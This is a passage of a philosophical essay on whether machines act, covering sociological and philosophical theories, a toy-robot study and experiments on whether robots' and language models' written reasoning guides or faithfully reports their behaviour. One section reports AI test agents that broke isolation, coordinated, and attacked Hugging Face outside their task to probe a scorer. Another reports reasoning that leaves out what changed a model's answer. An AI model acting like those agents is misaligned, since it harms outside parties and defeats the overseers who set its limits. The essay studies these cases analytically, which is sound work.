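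At the highest level, someone uses words such as "believe", "want" and "intend" to interpret the behaviour, or the system uses such concepts to control it. The computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out that we can consistently say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, though this gains us little because we already understand how thermostats work. Some programmers build these concepts into their software by labelling items in its memory as beliefs, goals or commitments, and the program handles each kind differently. It keeps a goal until it achieves the goal or determines that it can't, and keeps a commitment until it fulfils the commitment or the other party releases it.

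Each level also has degrees. A speed bump changes traffic for as long as it is there, while a stalled car disrupts it for an hour. One program picks from a short list of options, and another generates its own.

The autopilot clearly reaches the lowest level and, because it adapts to gusts of wind, to some extent the middle one. It may even reach the lower end of the highest level whenever the pilots explain its behaviour by what it "wants" to do. For Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, action without an acting subject means that we can speak of action, and ask how it is distributed, before finding anyone with a mind. They do not deny that pilots have minds, but none of their three levels requires anyone to occupy the performer's standpoint.

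The middle level requires the ability to do otherwise only in a weak sense. The autopilot would have raised the nose if the plane had been too low, and a thermostat could have done otherwise in the same sense. When we say that the captain could have diverted to another island, many people mean that she could have done so in exactly the same circumstances. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone ever has this stronger ability, and the graded concept avoids the dispute by not requiring it. The highest level concerns the words people and programs use, but those who deny that machines act think these words are false when applied to machines.

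### Agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders reached a similar position from computer science in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). In their view, we can't say whether something is an agent until we have specified which of its features we are observing. They call a set of such features a level of abstraction. At a given level, a system is an agent if it is interactive (it and its surroundings affect each other), autonomous (it can change its state without a direct outside cause) and adaptable (its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state).

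One of Floridi and Sanders's examples is a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the British researcher Donald Michie made out of matchboxes in the early 1960s. Each box stands for a position and contains beads, with one colour for each possible move. The operator draws a bead at random and makes the corresponding move. Suppose the box for the empty board contains four beads each for the centre, a corner and a side. The machine then opens in the centre with a probability of 4/12, or 33 per cent. If it does so and wins, the operator adds three beads of that colour, and the probability rises to 7/15, or 47 per cent. The machine appears to learn if an observer watches only a series of games, but an observer who also watches the beads sees the operator applying the same fixed rule after every game. Floridi and Sanders consider the machine adaptable, and therefore an agent, only at the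 first observer's level of abstraction.

A conventional autopilot fails this test at most levels of abstraction, because following the beam today doesn't change the rules it will use tomorrow. An autopilot that learned from each landing could pass. Passing wouldn't require a mind, because the definition doesn't mention one. Here, "without an acting subject" means that we can identify agents without considering whether they have mental states.

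It seems odd that the matchboxes stop being an agent when somebody looks inside. Floridi and Sanders can answer that the purpose of an inquiry determines the appropriate level of abstraction, so the choice isn't arbitrary. But if our purpose is to find out whether acting involves more than an observer of the games can see, we cannot choose a level that leaves out whatever that observer can't see.

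They also separate accountability from responsibility. They count a search-and-rescue dog as a source of moral good because it saves lives, although the search is only a game to the dog and it is not responsible for anything. A program can likewise be accountable for harm it causes, and the appropriate response is to modify, disconnect or delete the program. But we treat a faulty toaster in much the same way, so being accountable in this sense does not make a program much like a person who has to answer for what she did.

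Fabio Tollon defends agents without mental states in a different way in *Do Others Mind?* (2021). He argues that anyone who requires inner states, as Gethmann and Henry do, faces the problem that we can't observe them in other people either. He therefore prefers functional criteria, which concern what a system can do. But his argument shows only that the requirement is hard to apply. The requirement could still be right, just as a museum may reasonably want only genuine Vermeers even though its experts can't always recognise a forgery.

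Floridi's position has become bolder. In 2004 he defined agents without reference to minds. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) argues that language models have no intelligence. According to Floridi, engineers have separated the ability to do a task successfully from the intelligence a person would need for it. A dishwasher, similarly, cleans plates without understanding anything about washing up. Evidence about how the machines work could refute this claim, whereas the earlier definition was neutral about what they are like. A critic could also accept that they lack intelligence and conclude that they succeed without acting.

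Anna Strasser suggests that some machines could contribute more to a joint action than a tool does without being full acting subjects. Philosophers often hold that people act together only if they share an intention and know about each other's part in it. Yet a father and his two-year-old can lay the table together, though the father does nearly all the planning. Strasser thinks some machines could take part in similarly unequal joint actions, and she speaks of quasi-actions. This describes a captain and an autopilot rather well. But the child will grow into a full partner, and the word "quasi" leaves open whether a machine would need more of the abilities it already has to become one, or something of a different kind.

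### Where "who?" gets lost

In *Oneself as Another* (1990), Ricoeur argued that Davidson's theory omits the agent because it treats actions as events. If a plane turned left because the captain wanted to avoid a storm and believed that turning left would do it, the captain is one item in the description of the event, as the storm is. The theory explains what happened and why, but leaves out the question of who did it.

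Davidson's defenders can reply that the want and the belief must be the captain's. Ricoeur would ask what makes them hers, since ascribing them to herself by saying "I" is different from listing the properties of an object. He also noticed that we can go on asking for motives indefinitely, because every motive has a history, whereas the search for who did something ends when somebody gives a name or says "I did it".

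The answers about the flight to Tenerife illustrate Ricoeur's complaint. "The radio beam" is a grammatical answer to "Who was flying?", but it won't help a passenger who asks because she is angry about the landing. Ricoeur accepted that an action can have more than one author, that people's actions become entangled, and that sorting out their shares can take something close to a decision. His argument shows that a complete list of activities may not tell us who acted. It doesn't show that someone must have acted, and if a storm had turned the plane, there would be nobody to name. The argument therefore can't rule out action without any subject.

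Others want to keep the word "agent" for human beings. The American philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in *Computer Systems* (2006) that computers are part of the moral world but not moral agents, because they have no mental states that could give rise to an intention to act. On her view, they have at most derived agency. There is also a practical worry that people will blame machines to protect themselves, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot.

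On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two planes. The Tupolev's collision warning system had signalled its crew to climb, but a controller in Zurich told them to descend, and they followed the controller. The Boeing's crew also descended, following their own warning system. German investigators found that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev's crew had acted against the warning system. They also criticised unclear international rules on such warnings and the Swiss air traffic control company's practice of leaving a single controller on duty at night. A Swiss court later convicted four of the company's employees of negligent homicide.

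Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer would see this as support for their approach. They point out that investigators and courts divide responsibility for air accidents much more finely than the labels "human error" and "technical failure" suggest. They also deny that talk of acting machines excuses people, arguing that we can find the right balance between people and machines only by examining what each contributes. But Johnson could accept the investigators' whole account of Überlingen, because one can record that a warning system influenced the Boeing's descent without calling the system an agent.

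### One minute with a toy robot

If no property of a machine settles whether it acts, perhaps the answer depends on how people treat the machine. *When a Robot Comes to Life* (Pelikan, Broth and Keevallik, 2022) examines this with Cozmo, a palm-sized toy robot with wheels, forklift arms and animated eyes on a screen. Six families in Sweden kept one for a week or two and filmed themselves with it. The article analyses sixty seconds of one family's recording, including every glance and gesture.

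The method comes from conversation analysis, whose practitioners look at how each person responds to what has just happened rather than speculate about what people are thinking. If I close one eye and you grin back, you have treated the movement as a wink, though I can still tell you it was only a twitch. Likewise, the researchers count a robot's movement as an action when the next person treats it as a relevant contribution.

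A young man named Niklas looks at the phone app that controls the robot Cozmo. He calls the robot "it" when he remarks that it has recognised him. Cozmo rolls towards him and says his name. Niklas turns to it and replies, "Yeah, hello," but a moment later he is looking at the phone again. The researchers classify the robot's agency here as "autonomous", in quotation marks because people had programmed the robot and switched it on.

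Then Oskar, a teenager, uses the app to teach Cozmo the name of his sister Selma. After scanning her face, the robot calls her "Se-ma". Oskar laughs and suggests it sounded like *senap*, the Swedish word for mustard. Selma, who had already asked him what he had typed, looks back and forth between her brother, his phone and the robot. The researchers call this hybrid agency, because Oskar set up the joke but could not fully control how Cozmo delivered it.

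Selma now holds out her fist for the robot to bump. Nothing happens, and she tries again with small variations. "He doesn't want to," Oskar explains. "But I want to," she protests. Oskar ascribes agency to the robot by treating its lack of response as unwillingness. Cozmo's sound designer told the researchers that the company had deliberately built in mistakes so that real malfunctions would blend in.

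Soon afterwards Niklas puts a finger in front of the robot's eyes and takes it away to see whether the robot reacts, treating it as a potential agent. Then Selma notices and points out the tiny camera below the eyes, and for the moment the robot is just an object.

One minute in one living room shows how fast people can switch between these ways of treating a robot, but not how often they treat robots in these ways. Pelikan and colleagues add that the family need not have believed Cozmo was anything like a living being. They compare people's willingness to play along to the suspension of disbelief in a theatre. Even so, they conclude that a robot's movements become actions only when other participants recognise them as relevant contributions. This is harmless as a rule for analysing conversations, but more controversial as an account of what it takes to act.

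### Whether ascription makes an agent

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer defend the more controversial view, at least as a general principle of sociology. They adopt Niklas Luhmann's thesis that actions come about through ascription and apply it to people as well as machines. In their account, people once credited gods with the power to act freely and only later credited every ordinary adult with it. Late medieval and early modern law extended legal capacity to associations and companies. Even motives are partly a matter of convention. The sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in 1940 that motives are terms with which people interpret conduct, not fixed elements inside a person, and that an adequate motive is one that satisfies whoever asks about the act.

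This does not make motives fictitious. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer observe that scholars may know that personal authorship is a modern invention and still want recognition for their work. They argue that we ascribe actions to people as well as machines, so ascription cannot be what distinguishes the two.

They are right about that. But if acting were only a matter of ascription, nobody could be wrong about who acted, as long as everyone agreed. Suppose Oskar had checked the app and found that Cozmo could bump fists only in a game that nobody had started. He would have had to admit that he was wrong to explain the robot's behavior by its not wanting to, even though his sister had accepted that explanation. People can also act when nobody ascribes anything to them. A woman who comes home to an empty house and turns on the light has done something, even if no prowler is outside to notice.

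The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart once held a similar view about language. He argued in 1949 that "He did it" mainly ascribes responsibility, much like a verdict, and only secondarily describes what happened. Peter Geach (1960) objected that we also say things like "If he did it, he will have left fingerprints", which ascribes responsibility to nobody. The words "he did it" must mean the same in both sentences, or we could not infer from the two together that he will have left fingerprints. Hart later gave up his theory. The objection also applies to machines. An investigator can say "If the autopilot flew the approach, the flight recorder will show it" before ascribing the approach to anyone.

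Ascription does create some facts. The captain is in command because the airline has appointed her and the law recognises the appointment, and she remains in command while the autopilot follows the beam. Whether the autopilot acts is a different kind of fact, unless "acting" just names such a status. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer can reply that a society also decides what counts as acting, but that decision doesn't settle whether the autopilot meets the definition, just as defining the metre doesn't settle how long a runway is.

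### Motives in an incident report

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent was a single run of a language model that could use software tools. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 communicated, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the episode for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They explain the agents' behaviour much as one would explain a person's. The attack, they write, "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their results. They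 also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, and the report sets out their reasoning for joining in anyway. This account cites a goal and a belief about how to reach it, so it has the form of a Davidsonian explanation.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives a different motive, reporting that the agents broke in to steal solutions. The two accounts can't both be right about the main motive, and the records of what the agents did are evidence for or against each. So a motive has to do more than, in Mills's phrase, satisfy the questioner. But a motive can help us predict what a system will do even if the system doesn't have it in the way a person does. For example, we can rely on a chess program to protect its queen without supposing that it is afraid of losing it.

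Journalists differ in how literally they take such words. The Decoder puts "motives" in quotation marks when describing METR's proposal that investigators ask what drove agents to misbehave and how training produced it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) uses no such marks around "knew" when it states that the agents "knew they were breaking the rules". Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with one of the investigators, has a chapter on understanding the AI's motives, followed by one on the dangers of anthropomorphizing.

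By Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's criteria, these agents come much closer to the highest level than the autopilot does. Intentional vocabulary appears both in the investigators' report and in the text the agents generated while they worked. Axios quotes one agent's text, which described the attack as out of scope and continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This looks like a reason for acting, and if the text helped determine what the agent did next, it was more than commentary. But it does not follow that there was anyone for whom the attack was "my" action.

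Ricoeur's question of who acted is unusually hard to answer here. One of the agents named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. A name would normally answer the question, but this one refers to a single run of a model, and other runs of the same model may have behaved differently. We could also name the model, the 700 agents together, or the company that launched them.

It was easier to say who had to explain what had happened. OpenAI had launched the agents and was responsible for supervising them, which is reason enough to demand an explanation from it, whether or not any of them was a subject. METR's investigators left OpenAI's own inquiry and planned remedies out of their study, and OpenAI published its own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had not been aware of what its agents were doing. One comment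 on METR's report, which appeared on LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, asks for the name of an agent that had declined to take part, so that "virtuous agents are honored and remembered". Another suggests laws that would compel AI companies to submit to investigations after serious incidents.

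## A robot that says what it is about to do

Some text that AI agents generated while attacking Hugging Face looked like reasons for acting. Several robots now generate similar text before they move. A robot might display "I am picking up the cup" and then pick it up. A person who said this would normally be expressing practical knowledge, since she knows what she is doing without watching herself. The robot's sentence might express something similar, or the robot might only be copying the way people talk.

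### From pictures to words to movements

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemini Robotics 1.5, a vision-language-action model. Such a model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into motor commands. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) presented a second generation, which can plan tasks lasting several minutes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes a further version.

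The company's technical report, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), gives the example of a robot told to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. A planning model looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast and issues instructions, such as to pack the rain jacket. A second model, which controls the robot, breaks each instruction into steps of a few seconds, such as taking the jacket from the wardrobe. It may break these into smaller motions, such as moving the gripper to the left. If someone kept asking why the gripper was moving left, the answers could be to get the jacket, then to pack the suitcase, then to prepare for the trip, in the order of means and ends that Anscombe described.

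In another example, a humanoid robot packs objects into a white bag. The model first generates text for picking up a yellow tennis ball "with your left hand" and a description of how the arm should move. Once the hand has the ball, the text changes to putting it in the bag, although no separate program has reported that the grasp succeeded. The right hand then reaches for a water bottle, which slips and lands near the left hand. The model then generates text for picking up the bottle with the left hand.

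DeepThinkVLA, a smaller model that controls a simulated arm, is easier to study because researchers can read and replace its text. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One part of the network converts the camera images into lists of numbers. A language model receives these numbers and the instruction, then writes a few sentences about the scene and the next motion. The network uses the images, the instruction and these sentences to produce ten small movements at once. Each movement consists of seven numbers: three for shifting the gripper, three for turning it and one for opening or closing it. After the arm makes all ten movements, the model receives new images and writes new sentences.

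We can write this as a product of two probabilities:

P(text, movement | images, instruction) = P(text | images, instruction) × P(movement | text, images, instruction)

The images and the instruction also appear in the second factor, so the movement may depend on them and not on the text. Suppose a cup and a jug are on a table. If the arm reaches for the cup with a probability of 0.9 when the text mentions the cup and 0.1 when it mentions the jug, the text makes a large difference. If the probability is 0.9 in both cases, the text makes no difference, even though the model always writes it first.

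Robots that write before they move are not always more successful. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* claims a sizable improvement on tasks with several steps, measured by a score that gives partial credit, for example half for unzipping a lunch bag and the rest for putting a banana in it. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm succeeded in 62.0 per cent of attempts without written reasoning and in 67.1 per cent when it wrote first. A version that chose its movement first and wrote the explanation afterwards did best, with 69.2 per cent. The explanation could not have guided a movement it had already chosen, so this version must have benefited from learning to write explanations during training.

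### Three conditions

Anscombe's contrast between the shopper's list and the detective's suggests three conditions for a robot's statement about what it is doing. The statement must not rest on observing the movement, it must help cause the movement, and if the movement does not match the statement, the mistake must be in the performance.

The wording of the statement matters less. The humanoid's text refers to "your left hand", as if someone were giving it an order. DeepThinkVLA's text describes "the robot arm" as being at the top of the picture, much as the people in Anscombe's imaginary society report what "A" is doing. An engineer could easily make either model write "I" instead, but Baker was right that a printed "I" proves little.

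The second condition needs some care, because people usually act without saying anything. The woman who turns on the light acts partly because of what she knows, whether or not she puts it into words. Many readers of Anscombe would add that practical knowledge is part of what makes the movement an intentional action, rather than a separate event that sets it off. An experiment can't test this directly. But if changing a robot's text made no difference to what it did, it would be hard to see how the text expressed the knowledge with which it acted.

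### What the robot gets from its cameras

The text comes before the movement, so it can't be based on observing that movement. This is a weak condition, since a fortune-teller's prediction also comes before the event.

Much of the text is nonetheless about what the cameras show. In one case, DeepThinkVLA's text described the arm as holding some cream cheese that it was still approaching. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) had another AI model check such descriptions against the images, and it judged only 69.3 per cent of the statements about whether the gripper held something to be correct. A person can usually tell with her eyes shut whether she is holding a cup. Engineers could give a robot similar information by measuring how far apart its fingers are, but DeepThinkVLA relied on two cameras.

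Relying on cameras does not always disqualify the robot. Anscombe pointed out that someone writing on a blackboard may look at the board to keep the writing legible, though she knows what she is writing without looking. Similarly, a robot may need to see the cup to reach it. So we have to separate two kinds of statement in its text. "The gripper is holding the cup" rests on observation and is often wrong. "Pick up the cup" does not report a movement, so it can meet the first condition. Whether it expresses anything like an intention depends on the other two conditions.

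### Changing the words

Trinh and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA on ten tasks in one simulated scene, where the images did not reveal which task the arm should do. With the right instruction and the text it generated itself, the model succeeded in 97.3 per cent of attempts. They then replaced the objects in the instruction, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box", and success fell to 11.5 per cent. When they kept the wrong instruction but supplied the text that the model had generated from the right one, success rose to 59.3 per cent and improved on all ten tasks.

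In the reverse test, they left the instruction alone and named the wrong objects in the text. Success fell to 76.5 per cent, and in one failed attempt the arm lifted the object named in the altered text, so the text can change what the arm does. But Trinh and colleagues had predicted that when the instruction was wrong, correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 percentage points of the normal rate, and it fell 38 points short. The wrong instruction may still have been influencing the arm directly.

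Karnik and colleagues got a different result from the same model. They kept the right instruction, changed only the text, and ran 100 simulated attempts with each version. The arm succeeded in 86 attempts with its own text, 90 with gibberish and 91 with no text at all. It also succeeded in 91 when they reversed the stated action, for example by writing "release" instead of "grasp". These differences are not statistically significant, and the experiment could have missed a real effect of up to about ten percentage points. Still, an arm that reliably did what its text described should have done much worse with the action reversed.

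Altering the text changed the commands to the gripper in 19 to 27 per cent of cases, but gibberish changed them about as often as meaningful edits did. The text seems to have disturbed the movements without directing them.

The two experiments are compatible. In the first, only the text named the right object, so the arm depended on it. In the second, the instruction already named the object, and the text added little. Trinh and colleagues also found smaller effects, of 3 to 6 percentage points, in three other sets of tasks, where the scene or the instruction left less for the text to specify. For this robot, the text seems to work like a second instruction, which matters most when the first is wrong. A person's intention is different. If someone tells the woman to turn on the light and she does so, her intention still plays a role, even though the request already specified what to do.

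*DeepThinkVLA* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, gives the text a larger role. When the arm dropped some butter, the model wrote again that the butter had to go into the basket, and the arm picked it up and finished the task. An older model without written reasoning kept repeating a failed grasp. But the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that the sentence caused the recovery. Testing this would require removing or changing the sentence just after the butter fell.

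The evidence is stronger for a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, which Karnik and colleagues tested in simulation. At one junction, the model's text called for accelerating because the light for traffic going straight was green, although the car was turning left and its arrow was yellow. When the researchers replaced this with text that called for stopping, the model planned to slow down. They also built a program that steered the model towards more accurate text as it wrote. This reduced the number of scenes with collisions from 46 to 32 in a set of 300 difficult scenes.

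With this program, the model wrote 6,066 statements about braking instead of 2,701, and the total reduction in speed after these statements rose from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. If the totals cover all the statements, the average statement preceded a slowdown of only 3 or 4 millimetres per second. The fall in collisions is better evidence that the text matters, though it doesn't show that the car usually brakes when the text mentions braking.

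Lin and colleagues found that the effect depends on what the model has to produce. They tested another driving model on two tasks. In the first, the model chose a direction, and they scored its choices from 0 to 100. Replacing its reasoning with an unrelated text reduced the score from 72 to 12, and reversing only the directions in its original reasoning reduced it to 17. In the second, the model plotted a path to a target, and the unrelated text increased the average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

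They also compared the probability of the correct answer with the model's reasoning, *r*, and with blanks, *r′*, in its place:

c = log P(answer | images, instruction, r) − log P(answer | images, instruction, r′)

The average was 1.81 for the direction and 0.09 for the path. Since e^1.81 is about 6.1 and e^0.09 about 1.09, the reasoning made the correct direction about six times as probable, but the correct path only 9 per cent more probable. Lin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning strongly influences decisions when it comes first. Judging by these figures, it seems to influence a decision that can be stated in a word much more than the path the car will follow.

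### The stated reason and the real one

Even if the text influences a movement, the reason it gives may not be the actual cause. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car that changes lanes, with a fallen tree blocking the road as the stated reason. If the tree is the real reason, the car should stay in its lane when someone removes the tree from the picture. They made such changes with image-editing software.

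They also had a person compare 200 pairs of outputs from a driving model before and after further training by reward. After the training, the model's path was often better when its reasoning was not, and sometimes when its reasoning was worse, so a better path doesn't prove better reasoning.

To make the model's reasoning and path agree, Foutter and colleagues trained it with a program that checks five links: scene to description, description to justification, justification to decision, decision to path, and justification directly to path. If each link held in 90 per cent of cases independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59 per cent (0.9⁵). The training made the reasoning more consistent and the car more responsive to the edited scenes. But they point out that a model could pass every check and still compute its path without using the text.

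*Fast ECoT* (2025) measures how much a robot's actions depend on its reasoning in another way, by interrupting the reasoning after each step and making the robot act immediately. If the movement is very different from the one the robot makes after it finishes reasoning, the later steps must have mattered. The difference was notably small when the robot had to act before writing any reasoning. One likely explanation is that the model had learned to control the arm before it learned to write.

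### Where the mistake lies

DeepThinkVLA often closes its gripper after generating text about opening it. Karnik and colleagues searched the text for words about grasping and releasing, and measured how far the gripper's fingers moved during the next ten movements. The fingers moved in the stated direction in 9.0 per cent of cases and in the opposite direction in 14.9 per cent. In the remaining 76.1 per cent, they moved by no more than two millimetres.

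These figures may understate how well the robot's movements match its words, because an arm on its way to a cup has no reason to close its fingers yet, and a word search can mistake a description for an intention. But even when the fingers did move, they went in the stated direction in only 37.5 per cent of cases, which is worse than tossing a coin, and a person whose hands did this would not know what she was about to do.

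The arm nevertheless succeeded in most of its tasks. If it grips a pot that it needs to hold while the text describes releasing the pot, the mistake is in the text. The program that steered the text raised the proportion of correct statements about the next action from 68.8 to 85.9 per cent, but the arm's success rate over 1,509 attempts stayed at about 78 per cent. DeepThinkVLA's text therefore resembles the detective's list more than the shopper's, except that the detective watches what happens.

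The humanoid with the water bottle comes closer to the third condition. When the bottle slipped, the aim was still to get it into the bag, so the robot had to change its movement rather than its description of the aim. One example can't establish that the text was the standard for the movement, since the original instruction may have been the standard instead. Stronger evidence would be a case where the text mentioned the left hand, the robot moved its right hand by mistake, and it then stopped that hand.

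Engineers can build this kind of response into a robot. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a gap between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its movements. As Karnik and colleagues summarise it, the method keeps the written plan fixed and selects, from several possible movements, one that follows the plan. A movement that doesn't fit the plan then counts as a mistake, as the third condition requires.

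This can go wrong when the plan rests on a false belief. DeepThinkVLA once described the gripper as holding a coffee pot and planned to put the pot on the stove, although the gripper was empty. If the arm had followed the plan, it would have moved to the stove empty. A person would notice that she wasn't holding the pot and revise her belief, but still intend to put the pot on the stove. To meet the third condition properly, a robot would likewise need to revise the sentence that describes what it is holding and keep the one that states what it intends to do.

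### What chat models report about themselves

Researchers have tested more directly whether language models can report what is going on inside them, but mostly with models that produce only text. DeepThinkVLA also contains a language model, but it is small and was trained differently, so we can't assume the results apply to robots.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic hid hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. As with Foutter's lane change, the reasoning often left out what had made the difference.

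Models follow their written reasoning more closely when they can't solve a problem without it. Trinh and colleagues cite work by Scott Emmons and colleagues, who inserted wrong steps into a model's reasoning on such problems and found that its answers followed those steps. Similarly, the robot arm relied on its text most when only the text identified the right object.

A language model can give a plausible but wrong explanation of how it reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked for its method, the model instead described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

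In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) then looked for better self-reports. He first recorded the pattern of activity that a word such as "bread" produces in a model. He then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in this test, noticed the thought and named it in about 20 per cent of trials at the most favourable setting. The word did not appear in the conversation, so the model could not have found it by reading. It almost never reported a thought when none had been injected.

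Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to practical knowledge. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, it more often said the word was intended and made up a reason. So its reply depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on whether the word suited the conversation. However, the model could be led to say it had intended a word it had not chosen.

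Later researchers found limits to these abilities. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), Ely Hahami and colleagues reproduced the 20 per cent figure with a much smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, but its performance collapsed when they changed the wording of the question or offered several answers to choose from. The same model correctly identified which of four strengths the added pattern had in up to 70 per cent of trials, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2026), in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, similarly found that open models could detect that something was unusual but could not reliably identify what it was, and often guessed common words such as "apple".

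Someone who lifts a cup knows *that* she is lifting it, not merely that something is going on in her, so detecting a disturbance is not enough. Even a perfect report of an inner state would not be practical knowledge in Anscombe's sense, because she did not think we know our actions by looking inward. Paul's view is more favourable to machines. She thinks people infer what they are doing from their intentions, and a robot could make the same inference from its written plan. But if its movements followed the plan as rarely as DeepThinkVLA's fingers do, the inference would usually be wrong.

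### An "artificial subject"

In *Behaviora*, the Finnish psychologist Nyman (2026) proposes giving robots a limited, explicit inner life. He divides a robot's behaviour into external behaviour, such as reaching, and internal behaviour, such as deciding, remembering or monitoring itself. Each piece of behaviour has a permanent address, so that different robots can store and share it. He calls a system with both external and internal behaviour an "Artificial Subject".

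His demonstration is a simulated arm that reaches for a soft ball. The user can choose a style, such as a ballet dancer's or a small child's, and a level of confidence. When confidence is low, the arm hesitates. As the arm approaches the ball, the program displays inner speech such as "I am not fully certain of the distance yet."

Nyman wrote the sentence in advance and linked it to that part of the movement, although it sounds like the product of reflection. The demonstration includes no sensing, so the arm cannot check the distance. The confidence setting makes the arm hesitate and also helps determine the inner speech. As Nyman describes the program, deleting the sentence would not change the movement. The sentence meets the first condition only because the arm observes nothing, and it fails the second. The third condition cannot apply because the program cannot detect when the arm fails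 to do what the sentence announced.

Nyman describes the demonstration as primitive and says he assumes neither consciousness nor any equivalence to a human subject. He suggests that a language model could later compose the inner speech, and that explicit records of internal behaviour could help people monitor robots. They could ask where a piece of behaviour came from and learn that the source was, for example, a stored episode or a learned rule. This would be useful, but it would identify a cause, and an answer to Anscombe's "Why?" has to give the agent's reason.

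We can call such a system a subject, but that does not make any action "my" action for the arm. Nyman's arm has internal behaviour because its designer gave that label to certain parts of the program. If this were enough to make it an acting subject, a washing machine that displayed "I am deciding when to rinse" would nearly qualify too.

### Two readings of the robot's sentence

On the more generous reading, some robots already have part of practical knowledge. They generate a description of what they are about to do without observing it, and the description sometimes affects what they do. They can also keep an aim when a movement fails. The driving model meets the second condition better than DeepThinkVLA, and a robot that selects movements to fit its plan partly meets the third. None of these conditions refers to feeling, so a functionalist could say that engineers only have to make the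 connection between description and action more reliable.

On the more sceptical reading, the sentence is another action scheme that the robot reproduces. Language models learned to talk about intentions from texts that people wrote, just as robots learned to move by copying arms that people guided. A model that has learned both will often produce a suitable sentence and a suitable movement in the same situation, without either depending on the other. This explains how DeepThinkVLA can do well with reversed text, and why Claude described the school method for a sum it had done differently. It also explains why Lin and colleagues' robot could do better when it wrote its explanation after choosing the movement.

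The robot learned its words from people, but so do children, so this doesn't count against it. People also make up reasons. In an experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005), participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. The researchers sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected, and participants noticed only about a quarter of these swaps. Many then gave reasons for a choice they had not made. But they still knew that they were holding a photograph and explaining a choice, whereas DeepThinkVLA's text is often wrong about something more basic, such as whether the gripper is about to open or close.

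The two readings predict different behavior when the robot's words don't match its movement. Suppose the daughter in the kitchen says "I'm lifting the cup" while she slides it across the table. If her father points this out, she can lift the cup, or say that she meant to slide it. Either way, she treats the mismatch as something she has to correct. If the robot's words are only a reproduced scheme, it will go on sliding the cup and generate another sentence about lifting it. A robot with part of practical knowledge would lift the cup or change its plan because its words and movement didn't match.
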